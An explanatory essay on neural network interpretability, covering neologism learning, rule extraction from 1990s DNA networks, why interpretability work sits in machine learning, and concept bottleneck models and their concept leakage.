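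One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word does not appear. The training data are pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the word.

When told to guess a number from 1 to 9, the language model Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7. It had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen answer in 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would find it 69% of the time in ten. Researchers taught Gemma a new word meaning something like "varied", which made its guesses much more varied.

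"Varied" is a human concept, though. Only one of the experiments started from the model's judgments instead, using a word trained on responses that Gemma had rated highly. Gemma gave responses that were "extremely" good in this sense an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for responses that were "extremely not" good. The difference is modest and reveals little about what Gemma's standard is.

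Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) addressed that gap in a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, and then prompted the model to describe what each word meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change and the descriptions produced 83%. But for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description produced only 32%.

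Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant "answer in one sentence". When the researchers told Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini, a different model that had never encountered the new word. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it affects the models as if it meant "brief", although no person would use it that way.

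A network's concepts can mislead people who read them as ordinary words. "Lack" passes a causal test, but a researcher who saw it in a list of descriptions would still misunderstand it. A new word avoids this false familiarity and gives people a way to refer to the concept and control the model, but they have to learn its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did. The method also doesn't show which activations carry the concept once the model has read the word.

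### Explanations for a particular person

Whether a concept fits may also depend on who the explanation is for. "Intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ) is an essential term for some doctors but means nothing to most patients. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato et al., 2023) therefore defines an interpretable representation as one that lets a machine communicate with a specific person.

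The paper's definition starts from *disentanglement*. A network's representation is disentangled if each of its numbers depends on only one property of the input, such as colour or shape. If one number rises both when an object becomes redder and when it becomes rounder, nobody can tell from that number which of the two has changed. The definition also requires *alignment*, meaning that the numbers correspond to the person's own concepts. A number that depends only on colour could fail this requirement by ordering the shades in a way that no person could follow.

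Measuring how often a learned concept agrees with human labels, which is the usual check, can miss these problems. For example, a number labelled "striped" might agree with the labels perfectly, because it is above 0.5 for every striped animal and below 0.5 for every other animal, but still be 0.7 for zebras and 0.9 for tigers. A later layer could then use "striped" to tell zebras from tigers, and an explanation that cited stripes would be misleading. This is called *concept leakage*, and Marconato and colleagues show that it is a failure of disentanglement.

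Making interpretability depend on the receiver is sensible, but it means that a unit no longer has a single correct label. A label that helps a dermatologist may not help her patient, so a published list of a network's concepts would need to specify its intended readers. Researchers would also have to collect examples from the people they want to help, since existing labels may use a familiar word in a sense those people don't expect. An explanation that suits its reader can still omit anything the reader has no concept for, including patterns in photographs that people cannot see.

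According to the philosophical paper *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), some accounts hold that a scientific model represents its subject because scientists interpret it as doing so, but people who build ordinary neural networks don't do this interpretive work. Less demanding accounts require only that people can use the model to draw conclusions about its subject. The paper considers these accounts more promising for networks, but warns that they risk making representation trivial. To avoid this, it proposes building constraints from scientific theory into the network's design. For instance, a physicist might design a network that can't violate the conservation of energy, so that at least one part of it has a known meaning from the start. This approach requires an existing theory, and it doesn't help anyone interpret a network already trained without one.

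## Why the work is concentrated in machine learning

Machine learning researchers do most of the work of matching activations to concepts. The most important of several plausible reasons is that learned representations have no labels. Machine learning researchers also have the models and the tools. In addition, neural networks dominate the AI that people use, and safety researchers tend to study the dominant technique. Still, the work is less concentrated in machine learning than it looks.

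### Numbers without labels

MYCIN's builders chose its symbols, so nobody had to search for them, even though its rules left some concepts out. According to *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a symbolic representation needs a set of symbols, a grammar for combining them in possibly endless ways, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. The arrays of numbers in a neural network usually have no such grammar, because the designer fixes their size in advance. In many networks, a single number also means almost nothing without the numbers around it.

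People search neural networks for concepts because the activations come without labels, but not every machine learning model lacks them. A decision tree is also learned from data, yet its conditions refer to named attributes such as age or blood pressure. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) uses this comparison to show that a safety problem can depend on the technique. A deep neural network classifier is likely to be hard to interpret, and a simple decision tree less so. The missing labels are therefore a property of one kind of representation, which machine learning researchers happen to build.

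### Access to models and tools

Interpreting a network takes much of the same equipment as training one. Activation maximisation and TCAV use derivatives, as training does. Ablation and patching require a researcher to stop a model partway through its calculation and change its activations. A psychologist who studies concepts may know far more about them than a machine learning researcher but have no practical way to run these experiments.

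People outside machine learning have contributed when they had access. A former world chess champion helped probe AlphaZero, and a doctor used TCAV to examine a network that grades eye disease. These cases suggest that lack of access is a barrier, though they are too few to show how many more people would contribute if they had it.

### Does safety research follow the dominant technique?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for this pattern in AI Topics, an archive kept by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The archive held about 111,000 documents for the years 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research papers and most of the rest came from the media. The team searched titles, abstracts and metadata for keywords that indicated 14 groups of techniques and ten kinds of AI system.

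In the most recent media documents, neural networks and general machine learning accounted for more than 75% of the mentions of techniques. This fits the idea that people want explanations of the systems they hear about. But mentions measure attention rather than use, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a technology can be widespread without being prominent in research, as personal assistants were.

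They then kept only the documents that contained at least one of over 100 safety-related terms, which left about 1,500 research papers. Techniques and kinds of system peaked later in these papers than in AI research as a whole:

| Technique or kind of system | Peak in all AI research | Peak in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | mid-1980s | early 1990s |
| Systems that search a body of knowledge, such as expert systems | late 1980s | early 1990s |
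| Planning and scheduling | late 1990s | a few years later |
| Agents | late 1990s | early 2000s |

They conclude that safety research lags roughly five years behind and reacts to whatever has become dominant. The pattern is consistent, but it rests on only 1,500 papers over 48 years, an average of about 31 a year divided among 14 groups of techniques. The curves also show shares that add up to 100%, so one technique's share can fall just because another is growing.

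Some interpretability researchers weren't following the dominant technique. They were already interpreting neural networks in 1991, when most of the archive's safety papers still used knowledge representation more than any other technique. The history of interpretability fits a five-year lag if one chooses the right dates, such as 2012 for AlexNet and 2017 for Network Dissection and TCAV.

### Two senses of "interpretability"

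Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also counted how often research papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each technique together with each of 22 safety issues. Some issues appeared with only one technique, such as adversarial attacks with neural networks and value alignment with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Interpretability appeared with many techniques, so work on it is concentrated in machine learning but not limited to it.

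The result depends on how interpretability is defined. The category used for the counts covered any lack of intelligibility or need for explanation, so it would include a paper about MYCIN's answers to WHY. Under that broad definition, it is doubtful that the work is concentrated in machine learning. If interpretability means matching a trained network's activations to human concepts, nearly all the work will be in machine learning almost by definition, because that is where the trained networks are. The counts also end before sparse autoencoders became popular and before most of the work on large language models, so the current proportions may be different.

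### Turning seven weights into one rule

In 1991, Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and their colleagues at the University of Wisconsin worked on *rule extraction*, the conversion of a trained network into readable rules. They started from rules that biologists had written about DNA. A program translated these rules into a network with a unit for each condition and conclusion, and the researchers then trained the network on examples to correct its weights. Finally, they turned the corrected network back into rules.

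Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, work through this last step for a unit called Z. It has seven inputs, A to G, each of which is either 0 or 1, and it switches on when its weighted total exceeds 10.9. The weights for A, C and F are all close to 6, and the other four are close to 1. The method replaces each weight with the average of its group, which gives 6.1 and 1.1. The possible totals are then:

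| How many of A, C and F are true | Lowest total | Highest total | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| One | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| Two | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| Three | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

The four small weights never change the outcome, so the method drops them and writes the rule "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z". This is an *M-of-N* rule, which is true when at least M of its N conditions are true. MYCIN's rule for Enterobacteriaceae, ignoring certainties, is a 3-of-3 rule. An older method that lists every sufficient combination would need separate rules for A and C, A and F, and C and F.

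Small weights can't always be dropped so safely. With a fifth weight of 1.1, one large input and all the small ones would add up to 11.6, enough to switch Z on. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that the combined effect of small weights is the usual reason extracted rules give different results from the network.

They tested the method on finding the boundaries between stretches of DNA that a cell keeps and stretches it removes when it makes a protein. The rules gave the same answer as the network on 93% of the training examples and were at least as accurate as the network on new examples. But they agreed with the network on only 31% of the training examples it got wrong. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants good rules about DNA, but it is a serious weakness for debugging, because the rules fail to reproduce most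 of the mistakes an engineer would want to explain.

### Where the names came from

The extracted rules were readable partly because the units had names before training. The method assumes that training doesn't change what a unit means. Towell and Shavlik found that this was usually true, but their method was limited to networks built from rules.

In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added hidden units that no rule described, so the units had no labels. The researchers named each one after the stretch of DNA it was connected to, until somebody could work out its biological significance. The numbered latents of a sparse autoencoder present the same naming problem on a much larger scale.

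Rule extraction is only a partial counterexample to the concentration in machine learning, since the 1993 paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. The paper does show that people in the field were combining neural networks with symbolic methods long before neural networks became dominant.

Ciatto and colleagues found 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models and 117 for putting symbolic knowledge into them. Nearly half the extraction methods use only a model's outputs, so they don't show what any activation represents. Most of the methods work on tables of data, and the rules they produce refer to the model's inputs. Such rules are useful when the inputs are columns such as "age" and "blood pressure", but not when they are thousands of individual pixels. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for only 27 of the 132 extraction methods, which probably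 limited their adoption.

### Connecting learned concepts to logic

*Neuro-symbolic* research combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Calegari, Ciatto and Omicini divide the systems into those that blend the two in one model and those that keep them as separate parts (*On the integration of symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques for XAI*, 2020). They trace many contributions to explainable AI back to the early 1990s.

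*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes concepts as the natural link between learning and reasoning. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used this link to justify a network's classifications of trains, but a person had to write their ontology. Lee and colleagues describe later work that learns the rules from concepts found in the network. They also describe a method that derives logical formulas, such as "zebra if (stripes and mane) or (stripes and hooves)", from concept activations and the network's predictions.

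Neuro-symbolic research is an exception to the idea that only people who train neural networks care about their concepts, but it has had to compete with networks that work very well without it. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2026) says that the results of neural networks since 2017 have raised doubts about whether neuro-symbolic systems are competitive, especially for language and images. These systems also still need the mapping, because a logic program can reason about "freight train" only after somebody has found that concept in the network or built it in.

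### Building named concepts into a network

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that designers can make systems easier to interpret by restricting them to concepts people understand. A *concept bottleneck model* is an attempt to do this with a neural network. Koh and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), although others had used similar designs for specific applications.

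The model first predicts a list of concepts from the input, such as "bone spurs" for an X-ray or "wing colour" for a bird, then uses only those predictions to produce the final answer. Each concept has its own unit, which designers name before training.

Suppose a model for animals has two concepts and computes

zebra score = 2 × (stripes) + 1 × (mane)

with a cutoff of 2. For a badly lit photograph of a zebra, it predicts 0.3 for stripes and 0.9 for mane. The score is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, so the model doesn't classify the animal as a zebra. A user who can see the stripes changes 0.3 to 1, the score rises to 2.9, and the answer becomes "zebra". Koh and colleagues found that corrections like this substantially improved accuracy on X-rays and birds.

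*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes how to train the stages separately or together. In separate training, the second stage learns from the true concept values. In joint training, it learns from the first stage's predictions, and a single loss penalizes errors in both the concepts and the final answers.

Training a network to use human concepts requires somebody to label the examples with concepts as well as answers. A collection of 10,000 photographs with 100 concepts needs a million concept labels. Lee and colleagues describe how a designer can avoid this by taking a list of concepts from a knowledge base, a dictionary of common words or a language model. CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space, then estimates how strongly each concept is present. This saves a lot of work, but the meaning of "striped" then depends on how CLIP represents it in its own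 activations, which nobody has labelled.

### When a concept's value carries something else

In the earlier example of *leakage*, the value for "striped" was 0.7 for zebras and 0.9 for tigers, although both have stripes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, called *task leakage*, as

I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*)

Here *C* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* is the model's value for it, *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* measures how much information one variable gives about another. Zebras and tigers are both striped, so the true value of "striped" is always 1 and gives no information about which animal it is. With equal numbers of each, the model's values of 0.7 for one animal and 0.9 for the other give one bit, which is enough to tell them apart in every case.

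*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that a model can rely almost entirely on leakage. In its example, a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", on data that contain no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts is always 0, so they should be useless. But if the first stage outputs 0.02 for "4" when the digit is odd and 0.08 when it is even, the second stage can use that difference to tell odd digits from even ones.

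Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would remove that difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts, by design, gave no information about the answer. The model was still highly accurate with unrounded values, but rounding them lowered its accuracy to about 0.5, as it should have with uninformative concepts. However, rounding discards the model's uncertainty, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* argues that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the values take.

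Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model classifies a person as male partly because its value for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team. A user who read the explanation would think that age had affected the answer.

### Do current versions remove the need for a mapping?

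Concept bottleneck models make it easier to map concepts onto activations, but they don't remove the need for interpretability methods. The designer chooses the concepts and assigns each one to a unit in advance, so nobody has to search thousands of units for "striped". Somebody still has to test whether the unit represents the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied the kind of interpretability methods that the bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary, and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

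Newer designs haven't solved leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of model, using a leakage score that is zero when the predicted concepts give no more information about the answer than the true ones do. The original design scored 0.052, and two later variants scored higher, at 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth, called ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low score doesn't show whether the concepts explain the answer. The comparison used a single training run of each model, so the order of the other three may not be reliable.

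Some other models let information bypass the concepts through an extra connection. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing this connection can make these models substantially worse at their task. This would make sense if the listed concepts don't cover everything the task requires. Designers can add concepts, but only ones they already have words for.

The layers before the bottleneck also remain unlabelled, so correctly predicting "bone spurs" doesn't show how the model detected them. A researcher can add a bottleneck to someone else's trained network, but if she replaces its later layers, the concepts explain the new model's answers, not the original's.
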